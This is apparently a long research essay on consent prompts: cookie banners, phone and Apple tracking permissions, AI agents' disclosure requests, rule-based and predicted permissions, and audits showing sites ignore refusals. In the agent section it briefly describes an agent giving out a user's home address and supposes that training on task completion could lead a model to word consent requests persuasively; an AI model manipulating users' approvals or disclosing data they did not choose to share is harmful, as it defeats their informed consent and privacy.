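Bielova and colleagues argue that the last three banners in the table brought people closer to their real preferences. In a survey after the task, 31% of participants said they were uncomfortable sharing their data in any way, and the researchers estimated that between 31% and 48% should refuse or customise. With the three banners, 34% to 47% did so.

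This is weak support, because general attitudes predict particular choices poorly. The wording about tracking also isn't neutral, since it mentions a drawback of accepting but no benefit. People who saw it were less likely to think that the choices were presented with their interests in mind. However, they were more satisfied with their choices, and a banner with no "decline" button seems unlikely to match people's preferences better than the neutral one.

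Results from the third site suggest that a banner's design can also affect people's choices on later banners. People who had twice seen a banner without a "decline" button refused or customised about half as often on the neutral banner as those who had seen only neutral ones. The third banner came within minutes of the others, and the effect would probably be smaller after a day, but an agent's prompts can also come minutes apart.

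### Differences between people that survive the design

Asking for consent is useful only if people's answers depend on more than the layout of the request. The best evidence that they do comes from *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025). In this study, 563 American adults installed a browser extension that displayed consent banners, first on 20 assigned websites and then during a week of ordinary browsing. The extension randomly chose one of six designs for each person and website, and it passed the answer on to the site wherever it could, so the choices had real consequences.

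On a neutral banner during ordinary browsing, 61% of answers were to accept all cookies, 14% were to reject them and 22% were to close the banner without choosing. The table shows how each of the other designs changed those shares, in percentage points.

| Design | Accept all | Reject all | Close without choosing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Reject" hidden behind a settings button | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
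| "Accept" hidden behind a settings button | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept" placed first | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Reject" placed first | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |
| "Accept" placed first, other buttons grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |

Hiding an option had far more effect than changing the order or colour of the buttons. This fits the French result for highlighting "accept" but not the one for "decline", where highlighting doubled refusals. Farronato and colleagues moved "reject" to the top without changing its colour, so they did not test that exact design. Their participants were also browsing for their own purposes instead of completing a paid task.

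Apart from these effects, people differed a great deal. A statistical model classed 45% of participants as strongly favouring accepting, 18% as strongly favouring rejecting and 37% as more selective. How readily participants accepted varied more than five times as much between people as between websites. On the neutral banner, only 30.8% of participants varied their answers from site to site, compared with 68.9% across all the designs, although some of that rise probably comes from counting more answers per person.

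Nouwens and colleagues also found that five of their 40 participants gave the same answer whatever the design, four always accepting and one always rejecting. When shown a chart of their answers, all five agreed that the answers matched their ideal preferences. Of the others who responded, 11 somewhat agreed, 11 disagreed at least somewhat and three were neutral. Utz and colleagues could not test whether people's answers were stable, because each visitor answered only once. But they noticed that about as many people declined when it took five or six more clicks as when it took one. They saw this as a sign that people who want to refuse will make an effort to do so.

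These results support asking people, since their answers provide information about them that the website alone could not. But people may also answer consistently out of habit. The four people who always accepted said they were apathetic about privacy or just wanted the window to go away. And if most people would answer the same way on nearly every site, there is less reason to ask on each one. In a May 2026 version of the study, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) estimate that a single choice set in the browser would improve users' welfare 150% more than a ban on manipulative banners would.

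### How to read an acceptance rate

Suppose a company reports that 70% of users accepted a request. To find out how much of this comes from the layout, one can show a second layout to a random half of users and compare. Let *a* be the acceptance rate under layout A and *b* the rate under layout B. Some people would accept only under B, and their share is *s*. Others would accept only under A, and their share is *t*. Everyone else gives the same answer to both layouts, so:

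*b* − *a* = *s* − *t*

The share of people whose answer depends on the layout is *s* + *t*, which is at least the difference between *b* and *a*. If moving one button raises acceptance from 50% to 70%, then at least 20% of all answers depend on the button's position, as do at least 20 of every 70 acceptances (29%) under the second layout. The true share could be higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The same reasoning gave the 42% minimum for shoppers whose choice depended on which gift card they started with.

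When Farronato and colleagues hid the "reject" button during ordinary browsing, rejections fell by 9.4 percentage points from a base of 14%, a drop of about two-thirds. Acceptances rose by only 5.4 points, because some of the people who would have rejected closed the banner or chose particular cookies instead. The acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show how many refusals were lost.

In the French experiment, the share of people who refused or customised ranged from 4% to 47% depending on the banner, so at least 43% of people would have answered differently under one of those two banners than under the other. We can't tell from this which banner was right. A small difference between two layouts wouldn't prove that the answers are sincere either, since both layouts may trigger the same habit. Anthropic's approval rates for Claude Code's prompts cover only one layout, so we can't tell from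 them how many approvals depend on the design.

### Permission prompts on phones

Phone permission prompts look much the same across apps, so it is easier to see what else affects the answer. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, recorded about 36,000 permission decisions by 1,719 Android users in ten countries and regions. Participants used their own phones for 30 days and refused 16.7% of requests.

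Refusal rates suggest that people were responding to more than the buttons. The rates ranged from 12% for storage to 30% for the microphone. Americans refused 12.0% of requests, while people in Hong Kong refused 32.7%. Participants also refused 26.9% of the requests they had not expected, compared with 12.2% of those they had.

The choice of buttons still affected how much access people gave. Android 10 let people limit location access to times when they were using the app, and two-thirds of those who granted location access on that version chose this option. The refusal rate was about the same as on older versions (17% against 15%), so most people who chose the limited permission would probably have granted a broader one if the prompt hadn't offered the limit. For 24% of all grants, participants said they would have preferred to give the permission temporarily.

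Apps can also explain why they want the data. On iPhones, the developer's explanation, often called a purpose string, appears inside the prompt. Cao and colleagues cite an online survey by Tan and others, in which people were significantly more likely to allow requests that came with an explanation. They also cite an analysis by Liu and others of about 83,000 Android apps, which found that a significant proportion of the stated purposes were incorrect. An explanation can therefore make people more likely to approve a request without making their decision better informed.

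In Cao and colleagues' study, participants refused 7.1% of requests with an explanation and 15.4% of those without, which suggests that explanations reduce refusals. But only 15% of apps gave any explanation, and their developers may have been more careful in other ways too. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between apps and between people, but explanations were not assigned at random, so other factors could still account for some of the gap.

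A bigger problem is how the study counted refusals. Many apps show the explanation in their own window before Android's prompt. Anyone who taps "Not now" there never reaches the official prompt, so their refusal is not counted in the 7.1%. Cao and colleagues found 540 such refusals in English alone. They did not adjust for them because only 15% of apps were affected, but those are the apps that gave explanations.

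The study recorded 1,804 explanations that led to an official decision, and about 128 of these (7.1%) ended in refusal. Counting the 540 "Not now" taps as refusals gives 668 out of 2,344 requests, or 28%, which is nearly twice the rate for requests without an explanation. This estimate is probably too high, because the 540 include some requests from web pages and one person may have tapped "Not now" several times. Still, the 7.1% rate could easily result from reluctant people dropping out before the official prompt.

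### Apple's tracking question

Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required iPhone apps to get permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Apple writes the question and supplies two buttons, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow", while the developer may add an explanation of the purpose. The analytics company AppsFlyer put the share of people who allow tracking at about 44% as of 2024, according to Farronato and colleagues. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) cites an early AppsFlyer headline that put it at 41% or more. These figures suggest that more than half of people refuse tracking, compared with the 14% who clicked "reject" on a neutral cookie banner during ordinary browsing.

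An obvious explanation is that Apple's question is rare and as easy to refuse as to accept. An app normally asks once and must accept the answer, while banners appear on one website after another and often make refusal harder. People who see a question less often have less reason to answer by reflex, and if refusing takes a single tap, agreeing saves no time.

These two features probably help, but they cannot explain the whole difference. Refusing also took one click on the neutral banners, and most people still accepted. Farronato and colleagues found no significant difference in choices between people who saw banners at most once every 10 minutes and people who saw them at most once every 60 minutes, though even the second group saw banners more often than most people install apps.

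Three other features may matter as much:

- People have to answer Apple's question before they can continue, whereas 22% of answers on the neutral banner consisted of closing it. Just over half of participants (52.2%) thought that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, although American websites usually treat it as acceptance. Once Farronato and colleagues took these beliefs into account, the share who meant to reject rose to about 30%.
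- Apple's wording mentions tracking, as the French banner with the most refusals did.
- Apple does not let apps withhold features from people who refuse, so refusal costs them less than many website visitors expect it to.

People may also consider the data on their phones more sensitive than their web browsing, as Farronato and colleagues suspect. The comparison cannot separate these causes because the prompts, populations and kinds of data all differ.

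Apple's prompt also shows that whoever controls the question may have interests of its own. Apple sells advertising too, and in March 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million for abusing its dominant position between April 2021 and July 2023. The authority did not object to the aim of protecting personal data, but found Apple's way of pursuing it neither necessary nor proportionate (Autorité de la concurrence, 2025). Users could refuse tracking once but had to agree twice, because Apple's prompt did not replace the consent that apps needed under European law. According to LexBlog's *French Competition Authority Fines Apple €150 Million for Abusive Implementation* (2025), the authority also found an unfair asymmetry that favoured Apple's own advertising and hurt smaller publishers most.

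Italy's competition authority reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple about €98 million, objecting that developers had to ask users for consent twice for the same purpose. Apple has appealed the French decision, but the Paris Court of Appeal had not ruled on the merits as of April 2026, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

Both rulings concern competition between companies, so they do not settle whether Apple's question distorted users' answers. But as the French authority described it, agreeing took more steps than refusing, the reverse of the usual cookie banner. By the same reasoning about acceptance rates, this layout can also change people's answers, and some users may have refused Apple's request because of it.

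### When an agent writes the question

The same company often designs an agent's consent buttons, supplies the model that writes the question, and benefits when the task is completed. It may also benefit from the data. Even without bad faith, a model used to sell a keyboard will naturally describe a disclosure as a step in the sale.

Muse could have asked Robb, "Send the pickup details so the buyer can collect the keyboard?" or "Give your home address to a stranger who may come tonight?" Both questions accurately describe the same message, but they would probably get different answers. In France, changing the words on two buttons raised refusals and customised choices from 17% to 47%.

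An agent can also word each request differently. A cookie banner stays much the same for every visitor, which is why Nouwens and colleagues could collect hundreds of them automatically and check them against the law. If an agent writes a new request for each user, an inspector would need records of what people saw. The agent could also adapt the wording to the person, for example by stressing speed to someone in a hurry. If a developer trains a model on how many tasks it completes, and users' refusals leave tasks unfinished, training could favour persuasive requests even though nobody intended it.

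There is little direct evidence on how much an agent's wording changes people's answers. Seymour, Alt and colleagues write in *Moving Beyond Clicks* (2026) that researchers still lack a systematic exploration of consent in the age of AI. Li, Khabra and colleagues compared plain prompts with detailed ones, and Yan varied how many prompts people saw, but neither experiment varied how persuasively an agent asked. Even for cookie banners, Farronato and colleagues left out persuasive wording because there were too many possible versions to test on their participants, and a language model can produce such versions without limit.

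The banner results may not carry over exactly, because people who refuse cookies can usually still read the page, while refusing an agent's request may mean losing the result they wanted. This gives them a stronger reason to agree, even when the buttons are equally prominent. A prompt could reduce the pressure by offering another way to finish the task, such as suggesting a public meeting place to the buyer. The Android users who chose location access only while using an app show how popular a middle option can be.

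Developers could remove some of the model's influence by having ordinary program code write the request. The code would copy the recipient and the exact data from the agent's outgoing message into a fixed sentence, with "allow" and "refuse" side by side. Closing the prompt would count as a refusal, as most of Farronato's participants assumed it did on websites. Someone would still have to choose the fixed sentence, and any reason given for the disclosure would probably still come from the model.

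A company could check its wording by showing two accurate versions to randomly chosen users. Bielova and colleagues had about 657 people per banner and calculated that this was enough to detect a difference of about 6.4 points, so a company with a widely used agent could run such a test very quickly. A large gap would mean that many approvals depended on the wording. It would also show the company which version gets more approvals.

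## Whether one answer can stand for later disclosures

The user's answer to even a fairly worded prompt covers only one disclosure. To ask less often, the agent has to decide about disclosures the user has not seen. It can repeat the user's first answer, follow a rule the user set in advance, or predict what the user would say. Each method will sometimes produce an answer the user would not have given.

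### Repeating the first answer

Phones rely on ask-on-first-use, so the best evidence on how long a first answer stays valid comes from phone users. In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) followed 131 people who used modified Android phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone picked a request an app had just made for sensitive data, such as location or text messages, and asked whether the person would have allowed it. Participants said they would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests.

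Participants answered prompts about some pairings of app and data type more than once. For the median participant, the first answer matched the later ones 84.6% of the time. Granting everything at installation, as Android did before 2015, would have matched only 25%.

The overall figure combines two groups that differ greatly. Just over half the participants refused either less than 10% or more than 90% of requests, whatever the circumstances. The others gave more varied answers. The table shows the median share of answers each method got right. The last column is for a statistical model that accounts for context.

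| Participants | Share of the sample | First answer reused | Context model after 12 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly always gave the same answer | 53% | 93.3% | Close to 100% |
| Gave varied answers | 47% | 64.5% | About 80% |
| Everyone | 100% | 84.6% | 96.8% |

A person's first answer predicts their later ones well if they always answer the same way. For people whose answers varied, it was right about two-thirds of the time, which is not much better than chance. Someone who refused 70% of requests at random would match their first answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

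Even these figures are probably too high for real phones. Android prompts the user when an app first uses a permission, but 79% of first requests in the group's 2015 study revealed no sensitive data. A person may therefore approve a harmless request, and the same answer will also cover later requests that do reveal sensitive data. Robb's "always allow" had a similar problem, since he chose it before any buyer had asked for anything.

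Saving one more condition with each answer is evidently not a reliable fix. Recording whether the app was visible helped in the 2015 study, but in 2017 saving separate answers for visible and invisible apps brought no improvement (83.3%, against 84.6% without it), even though visibility influenced the people who gave varied answers.

The context model did better by combining several clues, including the type of data, the time of day, whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on the screen, and how often the user had refused similar requests. It learned from other people's answers and from the new user's answers to the first few prompts. Wijesekera and colleagues suggest that the app on the screen may matter because people feel more at risk with a banking app open than with a game.

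After 12 prompts, about as many as ask-on-first-use needed, the model matched 96.8% of answers. People who are easy to predict raise this figure a lot. For people whose answers varied, the model cut errors by 43% but still got about one answer in five wrong. Asking is most useful for these people, because nobody can guess their answers from a general habit.

Refusing also had no effect on the phone, so participants lost nothing by it. When Cao and colleagues recorded real permission decisions, people refused only 16.7% of requests. Some of the gap arises because many of the hypothetical prompts concerned apps running in the background. But participants might also have been more consistent, or more permissive, if a refusal had stopped an app from working.

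### Answers that expire

Google has since limited how long some answers last. Android's one-time option covers location, the microphone and the camera, according to Android Developers, Google's documentation site. Since version 11, Android also withdraws permissions from apps that have gone unused for at least three months, as 9to5Google reported. Google planned to begin extending these withdrawals to phones running Android 6 to 10 in December 2021, according to the Android Developers Blog (2021).

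Three months without use is good evidence that someone no longer needs an app, but it doesn't show whether their circumstances have changed. If a person opens an app every week, their answer stays in force indefinitely. Muse had been available for only about three weeks when it gave out Robb's address, so a similar limit would not have helped him.

It would make more sense for an agent's permission to end with the task. Permission to give an address to buyers of a keyboard could lapse once the keyboard is sold. This would protect Robb in later sales, but the disclosure he objected to happened during the task.

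### Borrowing answers from similar people

A system can also ask a user fewer questions by using other people's answers. In *Follow My Recommendations*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) built a privacy assistant that recommends permission settings for Android apps. In their project summary, *A Personalized Privacy Assistant for Mobile App Permissions*, they estimate that an average user may have to configure 100 or more permissions, because people have 50 or more apps and many request two or three permissions each.

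The assistant asks the user some questions, assigns them to a profile of people with similar preferences, and recommends that profile's settings. To build the recommendations, the researchers first collected preferences from 84 Android users, according to an early draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny*. *Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy Settings* (Schaffhauser, 2016) reports that people adopted 79% of the recommendations when the researchers tested the assistant.

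That high rate measures acceptance rather than accuracy. People tend to keep whatever a system suggests, as the cookie banners with ticked boxes showed, and some would probably have accepted a different recommendation just as readily. Wijesekera and colleagues also object that the recommendations are static. Once a user accepts one, an app gets the same answer for every later request, so the assistant helps with the initial choice but not when circumstances change. They add that the project's participants were unusually concerned about privacy and good with technology, so its profiles might fit other people less well.

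### Rules the user writes in advance

With a standing rule, the user decides before any request arrives. Yan tested this in August 2026 by having a third group write rules in the experiment that simulated a day of email, travel and errands. Of the 113 participants, 34 approved or refused each action individually, 44 decided only on the actions that an automatic reviewer passed to them, and 35 wrote rules.

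The rule writers chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The interface had no default choices. Five of the 18 actions, such as adding a confirmed trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically. The rules applied to the other 13.

People who had set their own limits blocked a smaller share of the seven unrequested actions than people who approved everything individually, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their share was also 14.5 points lower than that of people with the automatic reviewer, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

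People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules left the decision open. 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. The table shows what happened to the unrequested actions under each kind of rule.

| Rule | Times chosen | Unrequested actions covered | Ran | Blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 10 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 114 | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 16 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
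| All | 140 | 245 | 148 | 97 |

In the group with rules, participants had approved by hand 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group without rules. Selection could explain part of this gap, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, and those who did see prompts were probably more permissive. But selection cannot explain the weaker protection overall, because in the group with rules 60% of all unrequested actions ran, even counting those that "never" rules blocked.

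"Ask" did not work as the cautious middle option it appears to be, but Yan's experiment cannot show why people approved more. Perhaps having set a rule made them feel the system was already protecting them, so a prompt seemed like a formality.

The rules also prevented fewer prompts than the totals suggest. The average fell by 7.1 prompts per person, from 18.0 to 10.9, but five of those disappeared because no rule covered the action, so the rules themselves removed only about two.

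Participants who wrote rules spent an average of 128.8 seconds on permissions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142.1 seconds for those who approved everything. The difference was not statistically reliable. The rule writers spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, so writing the rules apparently took about half a minute. They would not need to write them again on a second, similar day, so the difference would grow to about 44 seconds.

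### Why people chose "ask"

It is hard to write firm rules for Yan's four broad categories. One category, sending information, covered both an RSVP to a dinner host, which the user had requested, and a public post about travelling, which the user had not. A rule that allowed one would also allow the other. Salerno and colleagues, who studied software practitioners, recommend that a permission system separate an agent's general powers from the user's request, which was not possible with Yan's categories.

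Before the simulated day began, participants had answered two example questions for each category. Their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules. "Ask" was a reasonable way for these people to say that their answer depends on the situation.

But breadth does not explain everything, because some people were evidently reluctant to commit to a rule even when they had a consistent view. In 22 cases, participants answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they chose the corresponding rule in only 11. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing the task required, yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask" and only 10 chose "never". They could not have known this in advance, and "never" rules in other categories did block 11 actions that the task needed.

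People's earlier answers did not reliably predict what they did later either. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a type of action, set an "ask" rule, and then received a prompt for an unrequested action of that type. Participants approved 24 of these actions. Some may have reconsidered when they saw the details, and others may have clicked through without much thought. A "never" rule would have held them to their first answer in both cases.

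The experiment involved no real money or data and lasted only one short session. Yan also recruited some of the rule writers after the other two groups were complete, which weakens the randomisation. But among participants who were randomly assigned at the start, the gap between writing rules and approving everything was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, though only 16 of them wrote rules.

A rule also works only if the system can recognise the cases it covers. Yan separately built a system that uses a language model to categorise tools by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules on 120 tools, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to a blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of those that did not. When the system sent uncertain cases to the user, misses fell to 11%, but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The participants' sessions used categories that Yan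 had checked by hand, so these errors would add to those the participants made.

### Turning one decision into a rule

A system can suggest a rule when people answer a prompt, so they don't have to write one from scratch. AgentScope, a toolkit for building agents, generates a suggested rule from the current request, according to its *Permission system* documentation. If the user accepts the rule, identical requests go ahead without a prompt. Michael and Roesner describe two research systems, IsolateGPT and GAAP, that also turn an answer into a rule for later tasks.

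Rules that cover only identical requests are fairly safe, but they save little work when the recipients keep changing. A broader rule saves more work, but the system has to guess which other disclosures the user meant their answer to cover. If a rule can either keep or drop each of a disclosure's five parameters, such as the recipient or the type of information, a single "allow" fits 2⁵ = 32 different rules, and the click alone doesn't show which one the user meant. These rules range from permitting only that exact disclosure to permitting everything.

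*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for comparing such designs, and uses it to test six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary of the result, a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one.

In one of their examples, someone asks an agent to forward the details of a family reunion, and only the user may know whether this person is really a relative. Suppose the user recognises a cousin and allows the agent to send them. A rule that lets the agent send reunion details to "relatives" would then depend on the agent recognising relatives, which it couldn't do the first time.

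Simulated users can reveal such a mismatch, but they can't show how often it would happen to real people. Brigham and colleagues also found that no design worked best in every situation, and that user input could considerably strengthen privacy and security. Broad rules should therefore save the most work where the harm from a wrong guess is small.

Designers can make rules more precise without making people fill in long forms. In *AC4A* (2026), a proposed permission system for agents, a user can write that the agent may see their calendar for July. The system converts this into a formal permission, which the user can check and change before it takes effect. But precise rules need upkeep. *AC4A* leaves the user to manage overlapping permissions, and removing one may not end the agent's access if another covers the same data.

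Yan suggests waiting until a pattern appears. After several approvals for the same recipient, the agent could propose a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Several answers rule out more of the 32 possibilities than one does. Such a rule would suit a courier or a colleague, but it would have done little for Robb, who was dealing with new buyers.

### Predicting the answer

Users don't have to state a rule if a system can predict their choices. In their work on automating permissions, Wu and colleagues used the answers from their user study to build an assistant that predicts whether a person would share a particular item with a particular tool.

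The study first tested whether people's choices were consistent enough to predict. For entertainment and smart-home requests, about 85% of participants either shared everything or refused everything. For shopping, finance and travel, only 32% to 44% did. People's choices also varied between tools within the same area. In travel, they chose "always share" for 43.9% of the items a calendar needed, but only 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, which held documents such as passport scans.

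Different people often gave similar answers as well. In 69.7% of pairs who had answered the same requests, the two people's preferences were similar for at least 60% of the data types. But participants granted most requests, so two people would often agree by chance. The study also compared answers to different questions within one session, so it does not show whether people would answer the same question the same way a month later.

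The prediction method has four steps:

1. A language model receives a short description of the user, covering age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. It also receives a list of the user's past decisions, each with the request, the tool, the type of data and the answer.
2. A separate program compares the user with other people. It arranges everyone's answers in a table, with a row for each person and a column for each request, and fills in the gaps using people who answered similarly. Online shops recommend products in much the same way, a technique called collaborative filtering.
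3. The system adds the second program's most confident predictions, which cover 35% of requests, to the language model's list as further examples. Adding the less confident ones made the results worse.
4. The language model predicts "allow" or "deny" and states how confident it is. A designer can set a minimum confidence, below which the system would ask the user.

The combined method predicted 85.1% of answers correctly, only slightly more than the language model alone (84.4%) or collaborative filtering alone (83.3%). Accuracy was 66.9% with no past decisions from the user and rose to 77.7% with decisions from one to four requests.

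Of the 7,563 answers in the test data, 5,244 were "allow", so a program that always guessed "allow" would be right 69.3% of the time, more often than the model without any history. But always guessing "allow" would let through every disclosure that people wanted to refuse. The model without history let through 30.6% of those disclosures, and the full model let through 15.2%.

The best-known result, 94.4% accuracy, applies only to predictions with a confidence of at least 0.91, which cover 25.9% of requests. On the illustrative day with 160 decisions, the system would answer about 41 and leave 119 to the user. At ten seconds per decision, the user would spend 20 minutes instead of 27, and about two of the automatic answers would be wrong.

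Even 25.9% may be optimistic, because Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always share" and "never share" answers. For data the tools needed, more than half of the answers applied only once and required the agent to ask again next time. People who choose these options presumably have less settled views or want to keep deciding for themselves. If they want to keep deciding, a correct prediction would still not give the agent permission to stop asking.

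### Twenty predictions in a row

An accuracy of 85.1% sounds high for one decision, but an agent makes many. If each prediction is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, then all of *n* predictions are right with probability *a*ⁿ. For 20 decisions:

- At 85.1%, the chance is 0.851²⁰, or about 4%.
- At 94.4%, the chance is 0.944²⁰, or about 32%.

The user would also have more work than the 32% suggests. At 25.9% coverage, the system could answer about 20 of every 77 requests with that confidence, and the user would have to answer the other 57. To have a 90% chance of getting all 20 right, the system would have to be about 99.5% accurate.

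In many of these errors, the model would refuse to share something the user wanted to share, which is annoying but usually easy to correct. The error rates reported by Wu and colleagues imply that the model wrongly allows a disclosure in about 4.7% of all decisions and wrongly refuses a disclosure in about 10.3%. Again assuming independence, the chance of at least one unwanted disclosure over 20 decisions is about 62%.

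Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they cluster by user. The model was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. It predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users. If errors were independent and accuracy were 85.1% for everyone, it would do so for only about one in 900 users with 42 decisions, the average number per person.

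So more than 4% of days have no errors, but those days tend to belong to the same people. The average is still about three errors in 20 decisions, and users who are hard to predict get more than that. One participant generally shared data about travel, health and the smart home but not about finance, shopping or social life. The model predicted this person's decisions correctly only 49% of the time.

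Errors also cluster by type of data. Predictions about hobbies and fitness goals were always right, while those about payment details were right 59.1% of the time and those about employment details 63.6%. An agent that handles one error-prone category all day could therefore repeat the same mistake. But a designer who knows which categories are error-prone can have the agent always ask the user about them. Many of these categories are sensitive, and people seem to take more care with sensitive data, so these prompts should be among the more useful ones.

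### Copying past mistakes

All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with what people clicked, so a prediction that repeats a mistaken click counts as correct. Over-permissioning was common in Wu and colleagues' user study, and a model that learned from those answers would learn to share too much too.

Suppose a person's clicks match what they would want on reflection 80% of the time. A model that predicted those clicks perfectly would also match the person's considered wishes 80% of the time. If the model instead predicts clicks with 85.1% accuracy, and its errors are independent of the person's, it matches those wishes only about 71% of the time (0.851 × 0.8 + 0.149 × 0.2). The second term covers cases in which the model mispredicts a mistaken click and so happens to be right.

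Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, provide some evidence of how often people would change a permission decision they had made. They asked 307 people in Britain and the United States to describe their privacy preferences in writing and then decide on permission requests from well-known phone apps. Language models decided on the same requests, with and without the person's written statement.

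Adding the statement raised the model's agreement with the person's own decisions only from about 67% to 70%. Participants then saw some of the personalised decisions, with the model's reasons. In the 611 cases where the model had disagreed with them, they sided with it 48.6% of the time, kept their own answer 42.1% of the time, and were unsure in the rest. A test that treats the original answer as correct would have counted all 611 as model errors.

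This doesn't prove the model was right in those cases. People had just read an argument for its decision and none for their own, and the argument alone probably persuaded some of them. A better test would also give them reasons for their original answer.

The study included six requests that an expert would refuse, such as ones unrelated to the app's purpose. Participants refused these only 55% of the time. A model from Mistral wrongly allowed 15% of these requests without participants' written statements of their preferences, and 24% with the statements. Following people's stated preferences more closely made this model less safe. But for GPT-4o, the other personalised model, the rate of wrongly allowed requests fell from 16.5% to 13.5%.

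Prediction has one advantage over a single click, because a model that has seen many of a person's answers can ignore an occasional accidental approval. But the model cannot correct for a mistake the person makes consistently, such as sharing a workspace name that no tool needs. Approval fatigue also causes consistent errors, because it pushes answers towards "allow". Wijesekera and colleagues warn that more prompts can improve a model's predictions but also risk habituation, which would make the answers it learns from less reliable.

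A designer could give more weight to answers people gave when they weren't tired, or to decisions they later reviewed. Wu and colleagues recommend letting users correct the assistant and withdraw permissions. Corrections would improve later predictions, but users have to notice an error first, and those who have handed their decisions to an assistant may not check what it shared.

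## Whether systems obey the answer

Refusing consent protects users only if the software acts on the refusal. Users can rarely check whether it does, because a website that keeps tracking them after they click "reject" looks the same as one that stops. Researchers have built crawlers, programs that visit websites, refuse tracking and record what happens next.

### What websites do after a refusal

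In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2019) built a crawler to check whether websites recorded visitors' choices correctly. They studied banners that follow a standard from IAB Europe, an advertising industry body. These banners store a short code in the browser, called a consent string, which lists the purposes and advertisers the visitor has accepted. Advertisers should read it before they use the visitor's data.

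In September 2019, Matte and colleagues found 1,426 European websites with such a banner, and 141 (9.9%) recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They then refused consent by hand on 508 sites that allowed refusal, and 27 (5.3%) still recorded consent to all five purposes in the standard. Another 34 recorded consent to some of the purposes, but the researchers did not count these because a site may claim a legal ground other than consent for some purposes.

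A site can record a refusal correctly and still set cookies. For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) built a crawler that went through a list of about 97,000 websites popular in Europe. It used machine learning to find each banner, click "reject", browse further pages and classify the cookies that appeared. Of the 16,231 sites with a reject button, 65.4% set cookies for analytics or advertising after the refusal. Among sites that used the IAB standard, 81.9% did.

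The two studies used different samples and took place several years apart, so they can't prove that the same sites recorded a refusal and then ignored it. But Bouhoula and colleagues think the difference in method could explain the gap, which would mean that many sites record a refusal correctly and track the visitor anyway.

The crawler's errors were mostly missed violations. In a manual check of 500 sites, 78 ignored a refusal; the crawler caught 49 of them and wrongly flagged 5 other sites. The most popular sites were more likely than the least popular to offer a reject button, but also more likely to ignore it (70.1% against 57.2%), so a proper-looking banner is poor evidence that refusing works.

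A newer audit suggests that the problem extends beyond Europe. For *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (2025), Tang, Bui and Shin visited popular English-language websites from eight places in October 2024, ten times each. At least one refused cookie appeared on 81% of sites visited from Australia, 86% from Ireland and 88% from California. These rates are higher partly because a site was counted if a refused cookie appeared in any of the ten visits. In every region, at least 90% of sites also set cookies that the banner did not list, so visitors could not refuse them.

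### A refusal that has to travel

Websites usually share data with advertisers, so a refusal may have to pass through several companies. In *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) traced refusals from company to company on 7,896 websites, visited from Californian internet addresses in late 2025. California lets companies sell or share personal data until the person opts out. People can opt out on each site or turn on Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends an opt-out to every site they visit.

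The site should record the opt-out in a consent string and tell its advertisers, who should then change what they do. Aziz and Wilson found losses at each stage:

- Only 46.6% of sites that supported the older of two string formats recorded the browser's opt-out. For the newer format the figure was 47.2%, up from 15% in an earlier study's data from April 2024.
- On ordinary visits without an opt-out, 82.7% of advertisers never received a string in either format, so they would probably not have learned of a visitor's choice.
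- After an opt-out, 5–7% of sites stopped loading tracking pixels, which are invisible images that report a visit. Another 57–64% loaded fewer of them, and 29–38% loaded as many as before or more.

Some of the remaining tracking may be legal. California law lets a company keep handling the data as a service provider if its contract forbids it from using the data for its own business, and Aziz and Wilson could not see these private contracts. A drop in the number of pixels also does not prove compliance, because the ads on a page can change between visits.

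Refusing through a site's own consent software worked better than using the browser setting, so replacing repeated clicks with a single standing rule would save people effort but make their refusals less effective. Agents that rely on outside tools face a similar problem, since a user's refusal may also have to reach the companies behind those tools.

### What Apple could and could not block

Apple controls both the phone and the prompt that asks users about tracking, so it can enforce part of the answer itself. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared two versions of 1,759 iPhone apps, one from before Apple's tracking rules and one updated since. The researchers ran each app for 30 seconds without touching it and recorded the data it sent. For the newer versions, they set the phone to refuse all tracking.

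Before the change, 26.0% of the apps sent out Apple's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognise the same user in different apps. Afterwards none did. An app could still request the identifier, but the phone returned only zeros.

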